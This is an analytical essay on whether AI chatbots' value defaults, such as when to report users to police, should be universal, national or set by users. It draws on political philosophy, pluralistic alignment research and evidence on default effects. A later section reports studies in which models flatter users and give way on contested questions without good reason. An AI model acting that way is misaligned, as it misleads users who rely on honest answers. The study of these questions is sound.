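Nussbaum gives some support to the idea that an attitude which has lasted 40 years deserves more respect than one which has lasted a month. A political principle is easier to justify if people will go on accepting it, and the women who learned to read or to demand clean water did not want to return to their old lives. Their new preferences lasted because they had experienced both conditions and could compare them.

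Other preferences last because people never get to compare alternatives, and many such adaptive preferences are lifelong. Nussbaum retells a story by Rabindranath Tagore in which a young husband sees that his wife will die unless he takes her away from his cruel family. He loves her, yet he stays, because generations of obedience to fathers are part of who he is. Nussbaum concludes that some people have no truer self underneath such habits. A value can therefore be deep, lasting and sincerely held and still be bad. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its medieval pogrom for centuries, but that long history gave the celebration no claim to respect.

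Nussbaum also raises the objection that any regime could justify itself by pointing to desires it has created. She answers that culture can blunt some desires but can't remove them, including those for food, health, security and the use of reason. This answer is of limited help with surveillance. The desire for security may be permanent, but we can't tell from it whether people are safer when a company reads their messages or when it doesn't.

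An attitude does not lose its merit because it fades. Suppose a newspaper reveals illegal surveillance and people are furious for a month, but then their anger fades while the surveillance continues. They may have realised it was harmless, or they may have got used to it. In the second case, their earlier view was the better one.

Durability does matter for practical reasons. A default that a provider sets this year will still apply next year, so a stable majority is a better guide than a sudden one to what people will want while the default is in force. A stable majority can also show that people have repeatedly declined to change their minds, but only if they were free to do so. Forty years of agreement under censorship would not show this. If a law on reporting survives several elections in which its opponents could campaign against it, that is a good reason to regard it as the country's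 considered choice.

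## Arguments for one default everywhere and for national defaults

If history gives a value no authority, a defender of national defaults needs other arguments, such as self-government or fit with local law. These arguments support letting countries make binding rules and letting an AI system use local information. They give much less support to a company that guesses a nation's values and builds them into a chatbot. The case for a universal default isn't decisive either, because the norms that the people who design it consider universal may partly be their own. The better policy depends on the behaviour. Tone can safely vary by country, but what the system states as fact and its grounds for reporting a user should mostly stay the same.

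### National defaults without relativism

It is tempting to defend national defaults by saying that morality is relative. This could mean any of three claims:

- Descriptive relativism: societies disagree deeply about morality, and their disagreements matter more than whatever they agree on.
- Metaethical relativism: moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group.
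- Normative relativism: it is wrong to judge or interfere with people who have adopted a different morality.

The definitions of descriptive and metaethical relativism follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), and the definition of normative relativism follows Wong's *Moral relativism* (1998).

Metaethical relativism doesn't imply that we should tolerate other societies. If moral truth varies between societies, the claim that people ought to be tolerant may be true in some and false in others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. On the more common version of the theory, people judge members of other societies by the standards of their own. A Californian company would then apply Californian standards to its users in Jordan, which is nearly the opposite of a national default.

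Normative relativism would support national defaults, but it is far too strong. If a society's morality required the persecution of a religious minority, a company that refused on moral grounds to help would be passing judgment on that morality, which normative relativism forbids.

The case for national defaults doesn't require deep moral disagreement between countries. This matters because most disagreement about surveillance is between people in the same country. In *Descriptive relativism* (1998), Wong notes that societies with the same values may need to apply them differently because their conditions differ. The previous section's thresholds for reporting users are an example, since one rule gave different results depending on how the police behave.

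Some views also fall between relativism and its opposite. Wong's later "pluralistic relativism" allows more than one true morality, but only within limits set by human nature and the need to cooperate. In his view, true moralities often share values such as individual rights and social utility but rank them differently. Nussbaum starts from an objective account of the human good but concedes that it sometimes permits several ways of living well, and that a community may choose between them according to its own practices. Somebody can therefore hold almost any view about moral truth and still accept national defaults within fixed limits. The remaining disputes are about who should decide and what the consequences would be.

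### The case for a universal default

The case for a universal default rests on four premises:

1. People everywhere share some basic interests, which human rights protect.
2. A provider should treat users alike unless it can justify a difference to the people affected.
3. Users and their conversations cross borders.
4. Governments that could shape a national default might use it against their own people.

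**Shared interests and human rights.** Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, starts from the philosopher John Rawls's observation that reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about value, and that even someone who knew the moral truth couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone. Building one moral doctrine into AI would therefore impose it on people who reasonably reject it. Gabriel looks instead for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on principles for a particular subject but accept them for different reasons.

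Human rights are the obvious candidate for a single default that people could accept for different reasons. One person may accept them because human life is sacred, another because they are part of a contract between state and citizen, and a third because they have reduced suffering in practice. Gabriel cites justifications for human rights from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

Appealing to human rights gives little help with the man who writes about his manager. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects both his privacy and her life, but it sets no threshold for calling the police. Gabriel acknowledges the more general problem that rights not to be harmed have wide support but leave many questions open, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat individuals, so someone must work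 out what they require of an AI system.

Principles written for AI might fill the gap. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 sets of AI principles by Jobin and colleagues, who found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents differ on what these words mean in practice. Companies wrote more of the documents than any other kind of organisation, and few came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. Gabriel concludes that it may be too early to speak of a global overlapping consensus on AI.

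Gabriel also suggests applying Rawls's "veil of ignorance" to AI. We imagine people choosing principles for AI without knowing who they are or what they believe, so that nobody can favour themselves. Gabriel thinks they would probably insist on safety and rule out actions that benefit nobody. In the reporting case, somebody who might turn out to be either the man or his manager would want the company to act on serious threats but not on venting. They would still know general facts, including that the police in some countries mistreat suspects. They might well choose a single principle that takes this into account and so leads the company to behave differently in different countries. Both of Gabriel's arguments therefore support universal principles more strongly than they support identical behaviour.

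**Equal treatment.** Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that the values in an AI system need a justification that takes seriously the claims of the people it affects. In the wary country imagined earlier, people's memory of a secret police would be a poor justification for giving the manager less protection. Evidence that reports put more people at risk there would be a better one.

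Treating users alike can still affect them unequally, because the same messages may have different legal consequences in different countries. This is a fair objection to strictly identical behaviour, but it gives a provider reason to consider what will happen to the user, not what most people of the user's nationality think about privacy.

If the man lives in France and his manager lives in Germany, their national defaults could give different answers about whether to report him. Gabriel mentions a deeper version: groups of decent people have often come into conflict because each group followed its own common-sense morality. National defaults would reproduce such conflicts in software.

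Gabriel also doubts that anyone can easily divide a global technology into national versions, and points out that the internet kept many of its original design principles despite governments' efforts to localise it. But companies already adapt their products to local law, so national defaults are possible. The difficulty of dividing the technology matters most when a conversation in one country endangers somebody in another.

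**Protection against governments.** A provider that promises to follow each country's values must find out what those values are, and governments will offer to define them. China's law on core socialist values is the clearest example. A fixed rule gives a company grounds to refuse a government. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), for instance, allows the company to give governments user data only in response to valid legal process that is consistent with international human rights norms, or in an emergency that could involve death or serious injury.

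But a universal default is also a more valuable target, because a government with enough influence over the provider could change it for the whole world at once. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns that if one institution embeds a single set of values in a model before anyone adapts it, that institution becomes a chokepoint. Defenders of a universal default can reply that users everywhere would notice the change and could object, whereas a change to one small country's version might go unnoticed abroad. This holds only if the provider publishes its rules and follows them, and even then a universal default only makes abuse more visible.

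### Whether universal norms are Western

Critics have long suspected that supposedly universal norms are Western. In 1947, while the United Nations was debating human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show that one culture's values are better than another's. The suspicion is newly relevant because models have been found to lean towards Western answers, and a developer may not notice a lean that matches its own views.

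*Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed version of this argument for AI. It uses the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between thick and thin morality. A thick morality is a community's full set of norms, including its ideas of honour, duty or piety. Thin morality consists of principles that are supposed to hold across communities, such as preventing harm. Leibo and colleagues argue that people learn both together while growing up and can't reliably tell which of their principles other cultures share. Designers who try to write down only the thin part will therefore include some of their own thick morality by mistake.

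The usual reply is that a common core can be much smaller than any culture's full outlook. Designers can adopt a rule against helping a government jail its critics without taking a position on whether adults should live with their parents, how to address a superior or whether God exists. Leibo and colleagues are probably right that designers will misjudge what belongs in the core, but this is a reason to keep it small and let people from many countries check it, and doesn't show that it is empty. Even they accept that coexistence often depends on widespread condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes, although they regard this condemnation as a historical achievement and not a timeless truth.

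Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, defend a universal minimum differently. Their "floor" consists of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They grant that this list comes from a particular tradition, but argue that each item has a benchmark outside public opinion. We can check accuracy against reality, for example, and honesty against what the model's own probabilities imply. The argument works well for accuracy but less well for lawfulness, which they define as the predictable and uniform application of rules, because a cruel law can be applied predictably and uniformly. It doesn't work for the balance between liberty and security, because there is no outside benchmark for how many innocent people a company may report to prevent one murder.

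Some evidence suggests that texts written by consensus keep their values better across cultures. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, asked a 2021 version of GPT-3 to summarise texts from various countries. It presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a case for immigration control. Documents from the UN and UNESCO changed less. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the language of consensus protects a text's values. But if these documents already favour Western liberal values, as some critics say of the Universal Declaration, an American-leaning model would also have had less to change.

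The method used to find common ground also matters. In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on the World Values Survey answers of eight countries and had pairs of them discuss divisive questions from a set of 457. When the American and Thai models debated, their agreements drifted towards the values of English-speaking countries. The researchers then tried a negotiation that rewarded each model for keeping its principles and for making proposals the other could accept. This brought the agreements closer to the midpoint between the two sides. Across the pairs, each side kept about 56 percent of its original value positions, compared with 50 percent in a debate.

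This shows that two sides can appear to agree on what is really only one side's view. It doesn't establish a real consensus, because models can't consent on anybody's behalf. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that a global consensus among people has real value only if it comes from deep and inclusive discussion, because those affected have a right to be heard and nobody has a monopoly on the truth. By that standard, a universal default written by one company's staff is at best a proposal.

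### The case for national defaults

**Self-government.** Before arguing for global principles, Gabriel considers aligning AI with the principles of justice of the society where people use it, if those principles have the right kind of support there. Rawls thought non-liberal societies could have an overlapping consensus of their own. People would then live under principles they had endorsed, without outsiders imposing any. Americans already do something like this when they criticise software that recommends parole decisions for violating American ideas of fairness.

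But a company's guess about a nation's values is not self-government, as the previous section argued, and the nation isn't always the right group to decide. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) describes democratic alignment as decisions by affected stakeholders. In the French-German case, the stakeholders include the German manager, who has no vote in France.

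**Legitimacy.** People may reject a rule they would otherwise find reasonable because they don't accept the authority of whoever made it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among people subject to a power that it is exercised rightfully. By this definition, an AI system may behave well and still lack legitimacy. Social media companies vastly expanded people's ability to publish, but the public questioned why a handful of firms should set the rules. Meta responded by creating an Oversight Board that works somewhat like a court. According to Abiri, the board can legitimise how Meta moderates content but can't justify Meta having so much power over public speech.

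Abiri proposes that a recognised public body adopt a "public constitution" for consequential AI systems, publish it with reasons and revise it regularly. Models used worldwide would follow a basic set of rules with local additions, because a single global settlement rarely gains recognition everywhere.

This is a good argument for national rule-making, but a rule can be legitimate in Abiri's sense without being justified. Abiri discusses research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legal form alone made policies seem more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship and there were no guaranteed rights or independent courts. A government could therefore make a repressive default more acceptable by turning it into a statute. Legal form had a smaller effect, though, than signs of fair procedure, such as giving people a hearing and treating them respectfully.

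One argument for national defaults is that they fit local law and expectations. Somebody who asks whether a contract is enforceable needs an answer for their own country. Kazeev and Phan criticise the habit of assuming American law, and add that career advice is incompetent if it ignores parents' reliance on their children in old age. Leibo and colleagues argue that a system required to be acceptable in every setting will be bland enough for the strictest one, and therefore less useful in most of the others.

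All of this is plausible, but it doesn't require a national set of values. The chatbot needs to find out which law applies and what the user's family expects, and it can often ask. Two families in the same street may expect quite different things.

**The power of a few firms.** If a handful of companies apply their own norms worldwide, a mistake in those norms affects users everywhere, and people who disagree have no alternative to switch to. Leibo and colleagues fear that one-size-fits-all alignment will provoke resistance and destabilise institutions. They propose "polycentric governance", in which users, app developers, platforms and regulators each decide some matters.

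National defaults don't necessarily reduce the power of these firms. If the same company writes every national version, it gains the power to decide what Germans and Nigerians value. The argument supports national defaults only if somebody outside the company helps to write them. It also doesn't favour nations over smaller groups. The communities that Leibo and colleagues describe include trade unions and religious congregations, and a union member may find that a national default fits no better than a universal one. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) also has individual users adjust their own systems within limits that larger bodies set.

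### Objections to national defaults

**Asking a government what its country values favours whoever is in power.** In Hungary, India and Turkey, people were on average less favourable to surveillance when a question mentioned national security, so a government that appeals to security may not reflect what most citizens want.

The best reply is to ask the people instead, though general surveys of values are a poor way to do this. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, argue that researchers should ask people about the values relevant to a particular AI system, because these can't simply be taken from a standard questionnaire. Abiri suggests that representative groups of citizens hear opposing arguments and then make proposals, which a public body must adopt or give reasons for rejecting. This could work in a democracy, but neither a survey nor a citizens'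 panel would reveal much in a country where people fear giving the wrong answer.

**National defaults could harm minorities.** Kazeev and Phan point out that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex relations, and that in many places most people disapprove of them. A chatbot that followed these majority views would treat a gay teenager's feelings as an illness. Defenders of national defaults usually respond by proposing minimum standards that apply everywhere. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025), for example, proposes a system that learns a community's priorities but rejects preferences for discriminating against minorities.

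This reply succeeds, but it means accepting that a universal rule has to protect the teenager. Some disagreement will also remain within the limits. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that people agreed least when they judged scenarios from their own country, perhaps because they knew how negotiable the local norms are. A foreign company may therefore assume that a country agrees on a norm that its own people dispute.

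A chatbot that infers values from location will treat a German living in Texas as a Texan. Inferring them from language could do more harm. A dissident who has fled to Berlin but writes in the language of the country she left may get answers that reflect that country's official views. Providers could let users correct such guesses, which would solve most of the problem for tone and advice. This wouldn't work for deciding when to report a user to the police, because someone planning an attack could choose the country with the highest threshold for reporting.

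A default that fits today's majority could slow a change in values already under way. Kazeev and Phan give the example of *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get a job. About nine in ten respondents in Egypt, Iraq, Jordan and Lebanon say it is common. Kazeev and Phan think a chatbot that helped users adapt to the practice would strengthen the institutions that make it necessary.

The survey answer shows that people see *wasta* around them, not that they approve of it. This strengthens the objection, because a company that mistook a common practice for a value would entrench something many people may want to end. A better measure of approval is whether people say that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable, and fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say so.

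Regular revision is the natural remedy, and Abiri proposes a version of it, as do Leibo and colleagues. But once most people use chatbots, a new survey may partly measure the chatbots' influence on their views. A universal default has the same problem on a larger scale, because it could slow change in every country at once.

### Which policy suits which behaviour

Kazeev and Phan sort differences between cultures into three tiers. Surface matters such as language and formality can vary freely. Real trade-offs between values, such as individual ambition against duty to one's family, can also vary. Practices that violate the floor, such as bribery, get no accommodation. This is a useful start, but it mostly concerns what a system tells people. It also matters whether the user can undo the result and whether somebody else bears the cost. With these added, the behaviours divide roughly as follows:

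| Behaviour | Same everywhere | May differ by country |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of fact | What is true and how certain it is | Which laws and local facts are relevant |
| Tone | Honesty | Formality, directness, warmth |
| Advice on contested choices | A fair account of the main positions | Local rules, services and consequences |
| Action against the user | Criteria for serious danger; no reports of opinions | Legal duties; evidence about the police |
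| Help directed at third parties | Refusal to help with serious harm or false accusations | What the law allows and how to do it |

**Statements of fact** have the clearest case for a universal default. The hard cases arise when a law interferes. Kazeev and Phan distinguish laws that require an omission from laws that require a falsehood. The European "right to be forgotten", which can oblige search engines to remove links about a person, requires an omission. They recommend that a company interpret laws requiring omissions as narrowly as legally possible and disclose their effect. If a law requires a false statement, the system can often decline to discuss the subject. If silence is also illegal, the developer has to obey or withdraw from the country.

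Tone is the best candidate for a national default. Chinese and American respondents differ far more about whether an AI should have feelings than about most other things. A wrong default also does little harm, because the user can ask for a different tone.

**Advice on contested choices** is harder. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises an argument by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov about the main ways of giving a model values: asking crowds, training on human ratings and writing a constitution. They argue that none of these gives a controversial answer enough justification or political legitimacy where reasonable people disagree. This is a reason for a system to set out the main positions instead of choosing one, whichever country the user is in.

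The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) offers a test for such answers, called maximum equal approval. As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their view, and the percentage should be the same on both sides. An answer approved by 70 percent of each side is more neutral than one approved by 90 percent of one side and 50 percent of the other, because the second favours one side even though the average approval is the same.

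The test doesn't specify whose approval counts. A debate about informing on neighbours may have different sides in Estonia and Canada, so a universal rule of neutrality could produce somewhat different answers in each. The test also gives people who are wrong about a fact a say in how the system presents it, so it suits disputes about values better than factual disputes, such as those about vaccines.

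**Action against the user** needs the strictest limits, because a report to the police is hard to undo and the user can't opt out. A company should publish one set of criteria for serious danger and depart from them for only two reasons. One is a public law that respects human rights, so a company shouldn't obey a law requiring it to report criticism of the government. The other is evidence that reports in a particular country do more harm or less good than elsewhere. This is not strictly a universal default, because the company's behaviour may still differ between countries, but any difference comes from laws and facts rather than an estimate of national character.

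**Help with actions aimed at third parties** affects people who never agreed to the conversation and may live in a country with a different default. Gabriel cites John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm somebody else. The principle still applies when a national majority approves of the harm, because the victim hasn't approved of it.

### The neighbour and the manager

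In the case of the neighbour who may be working while drawing unemployment benefit, the chatbot's answer should vary between countries almost only in its facts. Many countries let people earn a little while they receive benefits, so the neighbour may be doing nothing wrong, and the chatbot should explain the local rule before it discusses a report. It can also be more formal in some countries than in others. If the user asks whether to report the neighbour, it should set out the same considerations in every country, including the chance that the suspicion is mistaken. It would be giving different advice if it started with the address of the benefits office in one country and with a friendly talk in another.

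If the user decides to go ahead, the system can help him write an accurate report but shouldn't help him exaggerate or invent evidence. The case is harder if the authorities punish minor benefit fraud with extreme cruelty. The system could then reasonably decline to help with the report, just as the company would take abusive police into account before reporting a user. The reason would again be what is likely to happen to the neighbour, so it would no longer apply if the authorities stopped punishing people this way.

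The chatbot can adapt how it urges the man who writes about his manager to seek help to the country he lives in, and it should know which services exist there. In every country, it should refuse to help him follow her. Whether he is venting or planning an attack is a question of fact, so the staff who review his messages should use the same criteria everywhere. If he lives in France and she lives in Germany, the staff then have to find out which police force could protect her and whether either country's law requires them to contact that force.

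## Arguments for leaving the choice to the user

Letting users choose works well for behaviour that mainly affects them, such as tone, level of detail and how a company uses their past conversations. Companies still need to set a default, because many people never change it. User choice also can't settle whether a company should tell the police about someone who may be planning an attack, because other people bear the risk.

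### Why ask the person and not the country

Most disagreement about surveillance is between people in the same country. A national default treats a German who dislikes facial recognition and a German who is happy with it as if they agreed, while a setting that users can change lets each of them choose.

Users also know their own history. Few people in Estonia, Poland and Serbia recalled being monitored by the communist secret services. Among those who did, about as many worried little about intelligence agencies today as worried a lot. A company that sets a default for Estonia doesn't know which users were monitored or what they concluded from it. So even someone who thinks past surveillance should affect a chatbot's behaviour has a reason to let users decide.

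Letting users choose also respects their autonomy. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) argues that control over a model can give people a sense that the technology is theirs. In *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026), users who had customised a chatbot reported more autonomy and ownership, though people who customise chatbots probably value control more than most. Stating a preference is a conscious choice, but when the system infers a preference from a user's writing, the user may not know that anything has changed.

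*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for leaving the choice to the user. If 60 percent of people like direct answers and 40 percent want caveats, a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings will be direct, and the 40 percent will get a worse product. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a poor fit on all three. Gârbacea argues that personalisation helps these users without making anyone else worse off. This is plausible for style, but it fails when one user's setting affects another person.

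### Personalisation within bounds

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, objected that a handful of people were shaping models for everyone. Companies typically relied on ratings from fewer than 100 paid workers, and in one case about 20 workers supplied 80 percent of the data. Letting users adapt their own models would spread that influence, but some users would adapt them to write hate speech. Kirk and colleagues therefore proposed three tiers:

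1. The model's provider must block content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence. What this covers depends on the jurisdiction.
2. The provider, or a business that builds on the model, can add its own rules, for example that answers on contentious topics present several viewpoints.
3. Users choose whatever the first two tiers leave open.

No tier can override the one above it. This arrangement keeps parts of the other two policies, because the first tier includes national law and the second includes a company's worldwide rules. Within the third tier, the company no longer has to guess what people in a country want.

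However, the tiers govern what a model writes, so a rule against generating threats doesn't determine what the company should do when a user writes one. Gârbacea's version is more useful here because it depends on who bears the effects. Under it, users may set tone, format and level of detail. Personalisation on sensitive or value-laden topics needs safeguards, while factual accuracy and protection against harm to third parties stay the same for everyone.

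### Pluralistic alignment

Research on pluralistic alignment asks how an AI system can serve people whose values conflict. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three kinds, which would treat the question about the neighbour's unemployment benefit quite differently:

- **Overton pluralism** means covering the whole range of reasonable answers. The system would give the reasons for reporting the neighbour, for talking to him and for doing nothing.
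- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a perspective that somebody specifies. A user who wants advice in line with his religion would get it.
- **Distributional pluralism** means matching the spread of answers in a population. If 60 percent of people would report the neighbour, the system would recommend reporting in 60 percent of conversations.

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating surveys but makes little sense for advice, since two users with the same problem could get opposite recommendations by chance. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes both cultural adaptation and personalisation as steerable pluralism. So national defaults and deference to the user can use the same technique and differ mainly in who steers the model.

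Even if users choose a model's values, somebody still has to set limits. Sorensen and colleagues point out that steering requires a decision about which perspectives to allow, and that Overton pluralism requires a decision about which answers are reasonable. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) notes that a model which readily adopts any political position may just be compliant. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) found that optimising for individual preferences can make a model less safe. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a large dataset of diverse preferences but does not recommend steering models to all of them.

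Kazeev and Phan propose a fixed set of minimum standards, including factual accuracy, and reply to the pluralists that these should come first. Gârbacea also keeps accuracy and safety universal, so the two positions are closer than they seem. They disagree more about what gives the limits their authority. Gârbacea would set them through open deliberation that people can contest, whereas Kazeev and Phan appeal to benchmarks outside public opinion. No such benchmark exists for reporting users to the police, so deliberation seems the better source of authority there.

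### How often people change a default

Leaving the choice to users still requires a default for those who express no preference, and that default often determines the outcome. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets with a total of 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. Pre-selecting an option raised its uptake by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices, the average increase was 27 percentage points.

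The effect varied widely. It was positive and significant in 46 datasets and not significant in ten, and in the other two, people chose the pre-selected option less often. Defaults had more influence in consumer decisions and when people were likely to read them as a recommendation or as the status quo. These conditions could all apply to a chatbot, which people use as consumers and which comes with its settings already in place. The ease of switching made no detectable difference, but few of the studies varied it much, and a chatbot setting three menus deep is harder to change than a box on a form.

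Some defaults are also easier to leave than others. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes a study in which 82 percent of participants chose to be organ donors when donation was the default, 42 percent did when it wasn't, and 79 percent did when they had to choose. If 79 percent of people want to be donors, only about half of the willing opted in (42/79), while most of the unwilling opted out (18/21). People who object to something may care more about the setting than people who are willing to accept it.

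Some evidence from ChatGPT suggests that few people change settings through a menu. Users once had to pick a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering, from a menu. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which can switch to reasoning automatically. The share of free users who used reasoning on a given day then rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7 to 24 percent, according to figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Willison (2025) quotes. These figures don't cleanly measure how many people ignore settings, because many of those who hadn't used reasoning may not have needed it, and a new model attracts curiosity.

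Some users are also more likely than others to change settings. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that sophisticated personalisation may mainly benefit people who are good with technology. Kirk and colleagues add that minorities may need the most changes, so they would do most of the work of adapting the system. A provider that defers to users should therefore choose its default for the people who will never open the settings.

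### A comparison of the three policies

Suppose a company has to decide whether a feature should be on or off, and the share of people in each country who want it on equals the share who accepted facial recognition in the survey by Kostka and colleagues: 67 percent in China, 50 percent in the UK, 48 percent in the US and 38 percent in Germany. We weight the countries equally and count everyone who did not accept as opposed.

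If the feature is on everywhere, it matches the wishes of (67 + 50 + 48 + 38)/4 = 50.75 percent of people. If each country gets what its majority wants, the feature is on in China and off in the US and Germany, and either setting matches half of people in the UK. That matches the wishes of (67 + 50 + 52 + 62)/4 = 57.75 percent of people.

Now let users change the setting. If a default matches a share *m* of people, and a share *s* of the rest switch, the final match is

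$$m + s(1-m)$$

| Mismatched users who switch | One permissive default | National majority defaults | Gain from localising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.75% | 57.75% | 7 points |
| 30% | 65.5% | 70.4% | 4.9 points |
| 73% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 1.9 points |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The 73 percent is derived from the meta-analysis. Suppose a share *a* of people want the feature, and a share *s* of those whose default doesn't match their preference switch, whichever way the default is set. Uptake is then *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*) when the feature is on by default and *as* when it is off. The difference is 1 − *s*, so an average difference of 27 points implies that 73 percent switch. This is probably too high for a chatbot, because participants in these studies usually had the choice in front of them. The 30 percent is only an assumption.

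A universal default that users can change does better than fixed national defaults once 14 percent of mismatched users switch (7/49.25). In this example, then, a setting that people can find and understand helps more than knowing their country. Asking every new user would in theory match everybody, but people may click through a long list of questions without reading them.

The example leaves out how strongly people feel. Someone mildly against the feature counts as much as someone frightened of it, and some of those counted as opposed had no firm view. The example also leaves out harm to others, so a setting that lets a dangerous man keep his plans private counts as a success.

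The result depends most on the assumption that both kinds of wrong guess are equally bad. Suppose instead that having the feature on when you don't want it is three times as bad as having it off when you do. In China, leaving it on would then cause 33 × 3 = 99 units of harm per 100 people, and turning it off would cause 67. "Off" would be the better default in all four countries, even though two thirds of Chinese respondents want the feature, so national defaults would have no advantage over a single one. This happens whenever the ratio is above about two (67/33). Such a ratio is quite plausible for features that share personal data, because users can turn on sharing later but can't take back what the company has already shared.

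### Other people and flattery

The most serious objection to deference is that third parties have no say, even though the neighbour may lose his benefits and the manager may lose her life. The usual reply is to let users choose only where they don't harm others, but that limit is too strict. Even an accurate report to the benefits office harms the neighbour, and the system may still help with it because the office is entitled to enforce its rules. The limit should therefore exclude only wrongful harm, and users can't decide for themselves what counts as wrongful.

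Deference may also turn into flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages from invented users and counted agreement as a fault only when the message called for correction or qualification. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Adding an earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, so the effect does not come only from matching the user's own views.

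Human ratings may contribute to agreeableness in AI systems, depending on who does the rating. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied answers to invalid claims about morals or relationships. On Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for one of two answers, users preferred the more agreeable answer 23 points more often than the less agreeable one. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values, raters from five countries preferred the less agreeable answer 2 points more often.

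In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that a system that mirrors every user can look diverse from the outside even though no user ever meets a view different from their own. They want models to show where reasonable people disagree and to change position only for a good reason, such as new evidence, and never because the user is annoyed. In their small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to follow users on contested questions without good reason. They acknowledge that someone has to judge which reasons are good.

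The best reply to the worry about sycophancy is that users can want something other than agreement. Kazeev and Phan note that people say they want honesty but often reward validation in the moment. If a user asks the system to point out mistakes and later gets angry when it does, the system defers to the user better by following the original request. Personalisation also doesn't have to mean mirroring the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that profiles built from past conversations made some models more agreeable but not Llama 4 Scout, possibly because Llama was bad at building the profiles.

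Some other worries about personalisation may be exaggerated. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated use than on whether it had information about the person. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and what they shared. But the study was short, and feeling close to a chatbot is a different problem from being flattered by it.

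### Pressure on users

A choice respects autonomy only if nobody forces it. Kirk and colleagues say that autonomy requires "unpressured" engagement. An abusive husband, for example, could set up his wife's account so that he can read her conversations. A government could treat the strictest privacy setting as a sign of guilt, or require people to turn it off.

Removing the choice can protect people in these cases, because nobody can pressure a woman into turning off a protection that can't be turned off. A provider could make a few safeguards mandatory, such as a ban on secretly sharing conversations with another member of the household, and let users change less risky settings. Users who would willingly have given up the protection would lose some freedom. Mandatory safeguards also don't protect users from a government that can compel the provider directly, so the provider may have to avoid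 keeping the data or leave the country.

### Guessing where a user comes from

When users never state a preference, a provider has a reason to guess. Nationality is an obvious clue, but the language someone writes in is a poor guide to their nationality. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Each of these is an official language in several countries with very different pasts. Among Spanish-speaking countries, Chile and Spain both had dictatorships, but Costa Rica has been a democracy since the 1940s.

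Correctly guessing a user's country reveals little about that user's own views. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) finds, using the European Social Survey, that naming a country in a prompt brings out assumptions about the country. These assumptions can be stereotypes, since people often agree about a nation's character and are wrong. Naming a country also moves models' answers only part of the way towards the answers its people actually give.

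Models may also guess users' characteristics without being asked. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) describes how they infer these from stereotypical cues, and cites earlier work in which models did not disclose this when asked. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) adds that users may not notice the profiling. A provider can reduce the harm by asking users instead of guessing, showing them any guess it makes, and letting them delete it.

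### Whether choice is a Western ideal

Leaving the choice to the user also favours some cultural values over others. *I wanted it to feel more personal* interprets customisation as a form of "AI individualism", and autonomy is one of the values that separate countries on the World Values Survey's cultural map. Someone who believes that elders or religious authorities should settle moral questions may not want to choose among moral outlooks, and may be even less willing to let their children choose.

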